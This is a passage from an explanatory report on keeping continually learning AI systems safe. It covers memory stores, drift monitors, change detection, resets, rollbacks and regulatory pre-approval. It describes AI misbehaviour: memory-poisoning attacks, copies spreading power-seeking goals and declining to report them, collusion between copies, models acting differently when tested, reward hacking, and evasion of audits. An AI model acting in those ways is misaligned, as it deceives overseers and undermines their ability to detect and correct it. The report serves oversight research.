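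A simple instruction can help a little. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references instead of rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### What reading the notes can miss

Notes that are harmless separately can cause harm when combined. In an example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, one email gave employee A's severance pay as £15,000 and another gave employee B's as £25,000. The memory system summarised the two figures as a range for European staff. When employee C asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised.

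Checking every combination of stored notes in advance is impractical. If the model retrieves three notes at a time, a store of 1,000 notes has about 166 million possible combinations, and adding one more note adds about 500,000 combinations. But only one combination reaches the model for each request, so overseers can check it just before the model answers.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in the request with those in the retrieved notes. It caught 97% of violations in the medical practice and 98% in the registrar's office. But the reported scores imply that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms, so blocking every flagged answer would make memory much less useful.

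*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes attacks that divide prohibited content among several memory entries or plant an entry that has no effect until later. It also points out that ordinary maintenance can change an entry's apparent source and how the system is allowed to use it. For example, a careless summary might present a customer's claim about refunds as the shop's policy. Overseers would need to compare the summary with the original entries to notice the change.

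The advantages of text disappear if the system stores its memories as numbers that only the model can interpret. A comparison program could then detect that an entry had changed, but not what the change meant. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a model able to read and write such a store without producing text could carry out long chains of reasoning that nobody sees. Even a store of readable notes can be partly opaque, because the search program may select notes by numerical measures of similarity that are hard to explain.

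Readable notes may also fail to show what drives an agent's behaviour. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered agents' memories in four systems and measured how their performance changed. Agents usually did much worse when the researchers emptied detailed records of past tasks or replaced them with unrelated ones. Doing the same to condensed lessons often had little effect. In one system that stored only condensed lessons, removing them made the agent less successful, but replacing their words with meaningless symbols hardly mattered. The agent apparently benefited from having a block of text in its context even when the text was meaningless. A reviewer who approved the original lessons as sensible would therefore have learned little about why the agent acted as it did.

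This finding complicates the explanation of the safety losses described earlier. When GPT-4o built up memories while it worked, the share of harmful web tasks it carried out rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length, the share fell to 38%. They concluded that the content of the memories caused the harm, not the longer context. But the replacement removed the whole memory block, so having such a block, whatever it contains, could still be part of the cause. The researchers could check this by repeating the safety test with scrambled lessons in the block. For now, overseers should read an agent's memories and also test how it behaves with them.

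### Why months of memory are hard to simulate

Invented notes can match the size of a real memory store, but they lack its history. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that the memories in a real store have survived a long process of selection. In the shop example, the parcel note exists because the jacket note changed what the assistant did and a customer liked the result. After a year, a note might depend on thousands of earlier answers, reactions and rewrites. To reproduce that history, developers would need realistic simulated users who respond to the assistant's mistakes over an equally long series of sessions.

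Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method takes less computation because it replays a fixed series of messages. With about 4,000 interactions and a snapshot every 200, testing 40 requests with and without memory at each snapshot requires about 1,600 answers per memory system. But the messages don't depend on what the assistant said, so the test misses cases where an undeserved refund leads a customer to ask for another.

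Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure. When the researchers shuffled the interactions, violations still generally rose as memory grew, although one system did much better after a full shuffle. A large collection of realistic notes may therefore be enough to find leaks of private information. It is less useful for finding habits that develop through feedback, such as the sudden change after a single rewarded refund. Developers could add such episodes deliberately, but they would have to think of them first. Memory stores from earlier customers would be more realistic, but the customers would have to agree to their use, and an older version of the model would probably have written them.

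### Values that spread between copies

Redwood Research argues that when copies of a model share a memory store, values involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread between them. Suppose one copy develops a preference for short answers and another develops a goal of lasting influence over its developer's decisions. Only the second has a strong reason to persuade other copies, because copies with the same goal could help it. It might therefore write notes intended to convert them, and its goal could become common even if it began in a single conversation. Redwood considers this dangerous because many such goals give a system reason to seek power.

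For a misaligned goal to spread through memory, one copy of the model has to write a persuasive note, the note has to survive maintenance, and other copies have to adopt the goal instead of reporting it. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and says nobody has seen a clear example. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that selection among written memories is probably weaker and more benign than selection during training, so if training has not produced power-seeking values, use after release is unlikely to. The commenter concedes that this is less reassuring if developers worked hard to prevent scheming during training but did nothing about it afterwards.

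Han and colleagues provide some evidence that behaviour can spread through a shared record. Eight copies of a model decided in each of three rounds whether to collude, and each copy could see what the others had done and earned. In one version, colluders gained 20% if at least four copies colluded and lost 20% otherwise, while copies that didn't collude neither gained nor lost. Training against collusion lowered its initial rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate then rose. In one run, five copies colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures deterred other copies, and collusion often fell almost to zero.

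The experiment shows that copies can imitate a strategy that is rewarded and abandon one that isn't. But we can't conclude from it that influence-seeking values spread better than others, because the researchers set the rewards and no copy was trying to change another's goals.

The nearest real case in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is that some chatbot characters, known as spiral personas, have persuaded users to call up the same character in other chats and to post text online that helps others do so. Models that tried to influence other models' training data were also playing characters that valued self-preservation or self-replication. These cases fit Redwood Research's argument, but they may also be the ones people are most likely to notice, since a harmless habit, such as a favourite phrase, could spread further without anyone writing about it.

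If everything an agent has learned is stored in ordinary text files, the agent may be able to spread more easily, because it could copy the files and start new agents with the same character without stealing any weights.

Overseers can look for a harmful goal spreading between copies of the model by tracking how often copies refer to a particular note, though they will also refer often to useful notes. Overseers could also ask a copy to search the store for notes that promote a harmful goal. Redwood Research warns that a copy may find such a note persuasive, which is also how the goal spreads, and decide not to report it.

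## Forecasting and monitoring behaviour when not every state can be tested

A released system can rewrite its notes after every conversation, and a million copies may each do so for a different user. Overseers can't fully test every change before it takes effect, but they can study in advance how the system tends to change, then monitor the copies in use for signs of trouble.

### Simulated histories and forecasts

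Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sandboxes in which a learning system goes through long simulated histories before release. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, have AI models play users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own next task. The system would learn as it does in use, except when the sandbox pauses learning at regular intervals to test it. A run of 200 simulated working days with a test every ten days would give a sequence of 20 behavioural profiles. Many such runs would show how ordinary use tends to change the system's behaviour, and how much effort an attacker would need to push it into a dangerous state.

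The runs also supply training data for a monitor that predicts behaviour. Each example links a system's earlier state and the inputs that followed to the profile evaluators later measured. After release, the monitor might warn that an accounting assistant is likely to stop querying suspicious invoices within a month, while there is still time to intervene. It should also estimate its uncertainty and report when a system is becoming harder to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues haven't built such a monitor, but they point to a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context.

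In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that forecasts violations, such as data leaks, within a single task. They ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and recorded 357 attempts. They assigned each step one of five risk levels, based on the data the agent had read, the tools it had used and whether its actions could be undone, then estimated how likely the agent was to move from each level to every other. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. On 72 attempts kept back for testing, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe attempts. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of violations.

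These figures are less impressive than they look, because the monitor may have learned little more than which kinds of task are risky. All the communication attempts and 80% of the data-handling attempts ended in a violation, compared with 3–4% of the others. Raising an alarm on every communication and data-handling task would have caught 97% of the violations in the 357 attempts, with false alarms on 12% of the safe ones. Forecasting months of learning is also much harder than forecasting the next few steps of one task.

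### Small differences that grow

Forecasting works only if similar systems with similar experiences behave similarly. Chaotic systems don't, which is why long-range weather forecasts fail even though meteorologists know the equations. Two copies of an assistant might start with the same notes and receive requests that differ by one word. That word could lead the search program to retrieve a different note for one copy, which would then give a different answer and save a different lesson, and the copies' behaviour would keep diverging.

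In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent, written Λ. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the time it takes a difference of size δ to reach size 1 as about

ln(1/δ) / Λ steps

If a difference of one in a million doubles every session, it reaches 1 after about 20 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would let the overseers forecast only ten sessions further.

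Tiny changes can alter what a language model writes. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny random changes to the numbers that represent a prompt, and the resulting chains of reasoning separated in sudden jumps. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied an artificial loop that feeds a model's averaged prediction of the next word back in as its next input. At some settings the loop repeats a phrase forever, and at others it is chaotic. Changing only how the computer grouped the requests, which affects rounding, changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

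However, two copies of an assistant can write completely different text and still behave alike, for example by being equally honest. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but anyone can predict that July will be warmer than January. These experiments don't show whether traits such as honesty are as sensitive as wording, and a predictive monitor depends on the answer.

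### Several places to settle

A system may also have several attractors, which are states or patterns of behaviour that it settles into from nearby starting points. Suppose a shop's assistant handles doubtful refund requests by retrieving three of last month's cases at random and following the majority. If it approved a share x of requests last month, the chance that at least two of the three cases were approvals is

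3x²(1 − x) + x³ = 3x² − 2x³

This is the share it approves this month. The table follows two shops that start on either side of 50%.

| Month | Shop A approves | Shop B approves |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 28% | 72% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

If every sandbox run happened to start below 50%, evaluators would conclude that the assistant becomes too strict. But in a real shop whose first customers told convincing stories, the assistant could start above 50% and end up refunding almost everyone.

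In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of the same model, their answers ended up in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Pairing a model with a different one changed where its answers ended up. Claude Haiku pulled other models strongly towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. They also cite a 2025 Anthropic finding that over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to an exchange of symbols.

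These debates suggest a problem for sandboxes, where an AI model playing the user might pull the system towards behaviour that real users would never produce. They don't show that one model has several attractors. Jones provides a clearer case, proving that two different repeating cycles exist at one setting of the artificial loop and that each attracts nearby starting points.

### Why good runs prove less than bad ones

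One sandbox run that ends badly proves that the system can reach a bad state. If every run ends well, the sandbox may still have missed a path to one. Evaluators who simulate 1,000 users without finding a problem can't put the same 0.3% upper limit on how common the problem is as overseers who test 1,000 random copies, because simulated users are not a random sample of real ones. Attackers will also look for the paths that the sandbox missed.

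Pacchiardi and colleagues make the same argument about chaos. Two nearby runs that separate are enough to show sensitivity, but ruling it out requires a guarantee that covers every state the system could reach. Separation doesn't always mean chaos, since shops that start at 49% and 51% also end up at opposite extremes even though the refund rule is orderly everywhere else. Either way, the separation shows evaluators that forecasts are unreliable near where the runs started.

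### Making systems easier to forecast

Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to design models that avoid both obstacles. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings any two states closer together when they receive the same inputs, much as repeated retraining does when users' data don't change too much in response to changes in the model. If the gap halves every session, about a thousandth of it remains after ten sessions. But the effects of old experience fade just as quickly, so an assistant would soon lose what its user taught it.

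A developer could also choose what the system seeks out. A curious system explores states that tests would otherwise miss, but it is more sensitive to small differences. A system that avoids surprises is steadier, but may settle into a habit that it can't leave. Developers could also limit a system's accumulated experience to the range where forecasts are still reliable, or add a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when a monitor detects a loss of predictability. The circuit breaker works only if the monitor detects the loss in time. All these measures are voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that market pressure will lead only some developers to adopt them.

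One possible objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true and want to test it with experiments on current systems. Another objection is that users already build new kinds of agents from language models faster than anyone can test them. The reply is that these agents also learn, at least within a session, so they need the same kind of evaluation.

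One existing method is to test a model after every learning step. This works in continual-learning research on a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general system that learns separately from each user. Another is to attack or retrain the model before release, which explores what it might become but does not account for what a particular copy has experienced since.

A more practical suggestion is to rely on filters that examine the system's outputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that filters may miss new abilities or react too late. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) offers some support for this. Three models had to track things such as budgets and warehouse stock over 100 turns, and their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within about 20 turns. Over the whole conversation, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the same question became more similar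 in wording, and its reasoning became only slightly less coherent. A monitor that checked for erratic answers would therefore have missed the failure. However, these were not the strongest models available, and a filter for dangerous content serves a different purpose.

### Measuring drift inside the network

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests monitoring the network's internal mechanisms as well. Checking 50 features that produce refusals would take much less work than trying every possible prompt, and the features might weaken before behaviour changes.

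Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested a monitor of this general kind. It covered seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the model instructions that expressed it and instructions that contradicted it, and recorded the model's internal activity under each. The average difference between the two sets of recordings gives a direction in the network for that trait.

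The researchers then trained adapters for four models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average internal state had moved in each of the seven directions. They trained a program on four datasets to predict the rate of misaligned answers from those seven numbers. The program raised an alarm if the predicted rate was above 6%.

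On 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones, or 1.8%, and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. With seven random directions instead, it missed 43.9% of the dangerous ones, so the choice of traits mattered. The monitor also worked fairly well when the researchers trained models on dangerous and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the harmless answers moved Llama's internal state 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but seldom caused an alarm.

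The monitor was less reliable when conditions changed.

| Test | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---:|
| New datasets, same models and training method | 1.8% |
| Extreme-sports answers | 6.2% |
| Training all the weights instead of an adapter | about 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion weights, no recalibration | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion weights, after recalibration | 16.4% |

The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not make it reliable again. This is a serious limit for continual learning, because one bad update that the monitor misses could make it unreliable from then on. Calibration also requires examples of dangerous training. Without the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues did not test it on hidden backdoors or on reinforcement learning,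 the method Cursor uses for Composer.

The monitor also didn't usually give an early warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before behaviour crossed the danger threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. It is probably most useful for choosing which copies to test fully, since it takes little compute to run once calibrated and doesn't require the model to write any answers.

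### Comparing one version with the next

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a measure of drift that needs no access to the network's interior. Overseers send the same requests to two consecutive versions and record the type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If g is the outcome that a version chooses for request x, the drift from version t to the next is

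D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Suppose overseers use 1,000 requests, and the new version answers ten that the old one declined and declines ten that the old one answered. The refusal rate hasn't changed, but D is 2%, and the overseers know which 20 requests to examine. Some of the changes may be improvements.

The measure D doesn't capture changes within one type of outcome. If both versions of the model answer a medical question but the new one gives dangerous advice, D doesn't reflect the difference, so overseers also need to score the content of the answers. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects how use has changed.

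Overseers also need to compare each version with the release version. If the model's responses to 1% of 1,000 test requests change at each of 100 updates, the same ten responses could be changing back and forth, or all 1,000 could have changed once.

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Overseers can also check a sample of the answers that real users receive. A common way to detect changes in these answers is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score that rises with evidence of a change and never falls below zero, and it raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

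Suppose 0.1% of a system's outputs are normally harmful, and the rate rises to 0.5%. A harmful output is five times as likely after the change, so each one adds ln 5, or about 1.609, to the score. A harmless output is slightly less likely, so each one subtracts ln(0.999/0.995), or about 0.00401. After the change, the average gain per output is

D = 0.005 × 1.609 − 0.995 × 0.00401 ≈ 0.00406

This D, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence each output provides. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the shortest possible average delay as about ln γ / D, where γ is the average number of outputs between false alarms. CUSUM comes close to this limit when false alarms are rare. With one false alarm per million outputs, the delay is

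ln(1,000,000) / D ≈ 13.8 / 0.00406 ≈ 3,400 outputs

About 17 of those outputs would be harmful. If the overseers check only one output in a hundred, users would receive about 1,700 harmful outputs before the alarm.

The calculation assumes that the overseers recognise every harmful output. If their classifier instead catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the share of flagged outputs rises only from 1.09% to 1.45%, and the delay grows to about 26,000 outputs. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, found a similar gap in detecting when a model starts making things up. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens, but a trained detector took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, mainly because its score used less than a quarter of the available evidence. It also missed more than two-thirds of all cases.

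A central service that checks a million outputs a day would check 3,400 in about five minutes, and would raise one false alarm a day. A personal assistant that gives 50 answers a day would take 68 days to reach 3,400, even if the overseers checked every answer. Checking every answer from a million such assistants would also produce about 50 false alarms a day.

Pooling the answers from all the copies detects problems faster. Suppose 1% of the million assistants go wrong in the same way, raising the combined rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.104%. A test calibrated to give one false alarm a year would need about 30 million answers, or 14 hours of use, to detect the rise, but it would not show which copies were at fault. Pooling also helped in Şenol's simulations. When accuracy started at 80%, the smallest drop that a monitor could reliably detect within 33 turns was about 50 percentage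 points with one conversation, 20 with six pooled conversations and 10 with 18.

CUSUM also requires a known normal rate. In Şenol's experiment, accuracy began falling on the first turn, so there was no normal period to compare against. Overseers of a new copy could instead use the release version's normal rate, provided the new user's requests are similar to those used to measure it.

### Tests that the system learns from

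The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that if overseers evaluate a learning system continuously, the evaluations become part of what it learns from, and it may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. It might also learn that formal questions and systematic probing usually come from evaluators, and be more cautious only when it is questioned in those ways.

Testing a copy of the model with learning paused keeps the live model from learning from the test conversations, but updates can still teach the live model to behave differently in tests. Suppose one update makes the model refuse 99% of dangerous requests everywhere, while another makes it refuse 99% in tests but only 80% in ordinary use. Both updates pass the gate. If users give higher ratings when the model refuses less, training on those ratings will favour the second update, even though the model never learned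 from a test.

Test questions can also reach the system through its users, for example if someone publishes them and others paste them into a chat. Overseers therefore need new questions regularly, in addition to the statistical reasons for not reusing test data. They can estimate how much less reliable an old test has become by comparing the system's responses to it with its responses to new, equally dangerous requests written in the style of real users. If the system refuses 99% of the old questions and 90% of the new ones, the old test overstates its refusal rate by nine percentage points.

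Nghiem and colleagues measured internal activity instead of written answers partly because a model that recognises a test can change its answers. Measuring internal activity could lose this advantage if the monitor's readings influence which updates the system keeps, because training could then change the readings without making the model safer.

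## Breaking the sequence into bounded stretches with resets and pre-approved changes

Overseers who detect a fault need a trusted state to return to. They can create one by breaking an endless series of updates into short stretches, each starting from a checkpoint they have fully tested. Medical device regulators instead approve a defined set of changes before anyone makes them.

### Releasing snapshots of an internal learner

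The most direct way to get a final checkpoint back is to keep the learning system inside the company and release frozen copies of it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers this plausible for agents whose updates are hard to interpret and can take them any distance from the tested version, as long as neither open-source competition nor regulators push companies towards wider release. The researchers are unsure how likely it is. The company would replace the released snapshot with a newer one as often as it could thoroughly evaluate one. Only highly trusted partners working on difficult research would use the learning system itself.

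Freezing a snapshot restores the last-mover advantage of safety training and testing. It also removes the need for induction, since evaluators judge each snapshot from scratch. But evaluators then have to examine a finished model, and the problems with doing that led Hubinger to propose checks during training. If the internal learner becomes deceptive, its later snapshots will probably be deceptive too.

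Snapshots are also out of date by the time they are released. If evaluation takes four weeks and the learner updates every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can, it will have produced 134 newer checkpoints by the release date. A shared snapshot can't adapt to each customer unless the company adds a memory, which would need its own checks.

The company's staff would meanwhile be working with a learner that nobody had fully evaluated. The researchers are unsure whether the main danger would come from this internal use or from released systems. They also expect open-source developers to eventually release agents with unbounded updates. If those agents were much more capable, companies might feel pressure to release their own.

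### Scheduled resets

If a released system keeps learning, its developer can return it to a verified checkpoint on a schedule. Suppose the system updates once a day and each update changes its behaviour by at most one unit on some scale. Resetting it every 30 days keeps it within 30 units of the checkpoint, whereas without resets it could be 3,650 units away after ten years.

Resets don't limit the number of mistakes in the same way. Suppose again that each daily update independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe and getting past the gate. A 30-day stretch then has about a 3% chance of containing a wrong approval. Ten years contain about 122 such stretches, so the chance of at least one wrong approval is

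1 − 0.9704¹²² ≈ 97%

This is the same as without resets, because the gate still checks 3,650 updates. The table assumes that the verified checkpoint really is acceptable and that an unsafe update stays in place until the next reset.

| Reset | Greatest distance from the verified checkpoint | Chance of a wrong approval in ten years | Average share of days with an unsafe update in place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
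| Never | 3,650 units | 97% | 73% |
| Every year | 365 units | 97% | 16% |
| Every 30 days | 30 units | 97% | 1.5% |
| Every week | 7 units | 97% | 0.4% |

Frequent resets therefore greatly reduce how long a fault lasts. But however short the stretches are, a wrong approval becomes almost certain over a long enough period unless the gate becomes stricter over time. This matters most for faults that do their damage at once, such as leaking a customer database, which an agent can do within a single day.

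The same fault may also return after every reset. A shop's assistant that is reset monthly but keeps learning from the same customers could become too generous with refunds every month. Resetting often enough would prevent this if the fault takes a while to develop. The simulated customer-service agent that collapsed after 60 rounds might have stayed safe with a reset every 50, but its developers would have had to know in advance roughly when it would collapse.

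If the system returns to the same checkpoint every time, it also never keeps more than one stretch of learning. Overseers could instead test the system fully at the end of each stretch and make that state the new starting point. The system would then accumulate knowledge, but it could also move further from the release version with each stretch. After 120 stretches of up to 30 units each, it could be 3,600 units away. Bio-creep would also be possible again unless every full test used a standard fixed at release.

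### Letting memories and adapters expire

Expiry is a gentler kind of reset. A developer could delete each note 90 days after the system wrote it, or replace a customer's adapter every quarter. The system would always have some recent experience, and old mistakes would gradually disappear.

A note's influence can outlast the note, though. In the earlier shop example, the parcel note would expire later than the jacket note that led to it, and could lead to another. A background process that rewrites memories could also prolong a note's influence. If it rewrites a note every 60 days and each rewrite restarts the 90-day clock, the note never expires.

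A stricter rule would give each new note the earliest expiry date among the notes the system retrieved while writing it. This would end the chain, but if the system nearly always has an old note in its context, almost all its notes would expire at about the same time, much like a scheduled reset. Developers face a similar problem if they train a new adapter on conversations that the old one influenced.

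### Repeating alignment training

Developers could also keep what the system has learned and repeat its safety training before each redeployment. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests daily character training modelled on Composer's update cycle, although Jackson and colleagues describe no such training for Composer.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that a small amount of safety training can be enough to offset the effect of further training on a model's safeguards. Researchers trained several safety-trained models on 60,000 samples from a chemistry education dataset, which raised the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) from about 2% to 20–60%. When they added 3,000 samples from the original safety training, the rate was about 2% again. Models that had learned their values from the beginning of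 training kept those values better than the others, but were no better protected against jailbreaks.

The safety samples made up only about 5% of the data, which would be practical in a daily cycle. However, the chemistry data did not reward misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that when user feedback rewards harmful behaviour, even large numbers of safety examples can fail to prevent it.

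Alignment training also doesn't return a model to its earlier state. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers made models misaligned, realigned them with harmless training, and then exposed them to malicious data again. A few steps brought back the full misalignment, and models that had initially trained longer on the harmful data relapsed faster. A realigned model may therefore pass the same tests as the original but be much easier to corrupt. Restoring the saved weights avoids this, because the later training never affected them.

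Cost is another limit. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that repeating the entire alignment process is impractical when developers need a targeted correction, such as after a change in regulations. It suggests training on current preferences with a penalty for moving away from behaviour that developers have already validated. Like other closeness limits, this penalty has the drawback of preserving old faults.

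### Auditing and rewinding

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a way to catch and correct misalignment in AI systems about as capable as human experts. Developers audit a model several times during fine-tuning, using many different methods. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary, correct what seems to have gone wrong and try again. For example, tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly corrected the problem by adjusting the fine-tuning. Developers keep monitoring the model after release, and a serious warning restarts the process.

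Under this plan, Anthropic largely gives up on making a confident, principled argument that the model is safe. It instead expects that about half a dozen well-built methods would together detect any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early system of this kind. It is less confident about systems that reason about AI safety much better than people do, because they might evade the audits in ways no human tester had imagined.

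Each new attempt also puts some selection pressure on the audits, because the process ends only when a model passes. Anthropic thinks developers with an excellent, varied set of audits might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three kinds of audit, even a few attempts could produce a model that evades them.

How much developers should trust a passed audit also depends on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose the audits catch 95% of misaligned models and never reject a good one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, then out of 1,000 attempts, 500 good models and 25 misaligned ones pass, so about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 90% of attempts go wrong, 100 good models and 45 misaligned ones pass, so about 31% are misaligned. A long series of failed audits is evidence that training often goes wrong,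 which makes a later pass less trustworthy even if the audits are as accurate as ever.

Continual learning would use up attempts quickly. If one audit in a hundred leads to a rewind, a central model audited every day would need about 36 rewinds in ten years. A million separately audited copies would need about 36 million.

### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback works only if overseers have a complete copy of the system from before the fault. They need to restore the memory as well as the weights, because a restored model could pick up the fault again by reading notes the faulty version saved. If an update overwrites every weight, *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends keeping the old checkpoint and testing the whole system against a frozen baseline before redeployment.

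One old checkpoint may not be enough, because harmful changes can take a long time to detect. In the earlier CUSUM example, a monitor needed 68 days to detect a rise in harmful answers from one personal assistant. A company that deleted saved states after 30 days would by then have none from before the rise. But storing many snapshots could become prohibitively expensive for agents with large memories, as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes.

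Restoring the system doesn't reverse what it has already done. Overseers can't recall an email or a leaked password, and a bank may not return a payment. OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update didn't help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice. Conversations with a faulty version also remain in the logs, where they could enter the next batch of training data. If the system wrote to a shared memory store, overseers also have to clean up the store and any agents that learned from it.

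A rollback also discards useful learning, which can be dangerous. A chatbot that loses its note about a guest's nut allergy may start suggesting recipes with nuts again. Overseers can read deleted notes and restore the useful ones, but they can't separate useful learning from the rest of a model's weights, so they have to retrain the old checkpoint on screened data. Anthropic warns that each rewind might discard large parts of an expensive training run. The old checkpoint may also have faults that developers have since fixed, or follow rules that have since changed.

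It takes less work to avoid learning from bad episodes in the first place. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests an algorithm that withholds each update until the system produces an output that a monitor approves. The system would then learn nothing from rejected outputs. But it would learn from any bad output the monitor missed, so developers would still need to keep old checkpoints.

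### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States normally need new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a law of December 2022, they have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, they can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how this works for devices that use AI, and the FDA's 2025 edition of the guidance keeps the same three parts:

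- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The plan should cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The FDA will also consider updates that software makes automatically and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them. A plan can allow a device to adapt differently at each hospital, as long as it describes the local conditions that would justify a change.

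One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care units that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms. Under the plan, the false-alarm rate has to fall significantly, and the software's sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) has to stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the original detected 90% of them and the margin were 2 percentage points, every later version would have to detect at least 88%. A version that meets both requirements can go into use without a new application.

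In a second scenario, retraining gives the software an unplanned ability to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer has to apply again.

These plans resemble the inductive argument, except that the regulator approves a rule for accepting updates and leaves the manufacturer to apply it. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which helps prevent bio-creep. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, it must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will keep repeated use of the same test data from biasing the results, and whether they have a plan for rolling back an update. But the guidance sets no error budget for the whole series of updates,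 so small risks of a wrong approval can still add up.

Few manufacturers use the plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. Researchers who studied these devices thought the process was generally accessible and could not identify what was stopping manufacturers from using it. The experience so far is also concentrated in a narrow field. Radiology accounts for 76% of the AI devices the FDA has cleared, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

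### European rules for systems that continue to learn

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, a provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

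Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and included it in the technical documentation. In many cases providers carry out the assessment themselves, so pre-approval, unlike at the FDA, may not involve an outside reviewer.

Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its future inputs. Such a feedback loop could arise if a hiring tool learned from a company's record of successful employees after its own recommendations had determined who got hired.

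The definition in Article 3(23) has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act originally required most high-risk systems to comply with the other two articles by 2 August 2026, and those in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, by 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies can confirm which dates apply in the current legal text.

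### Applying pre-approval to general-purpose models

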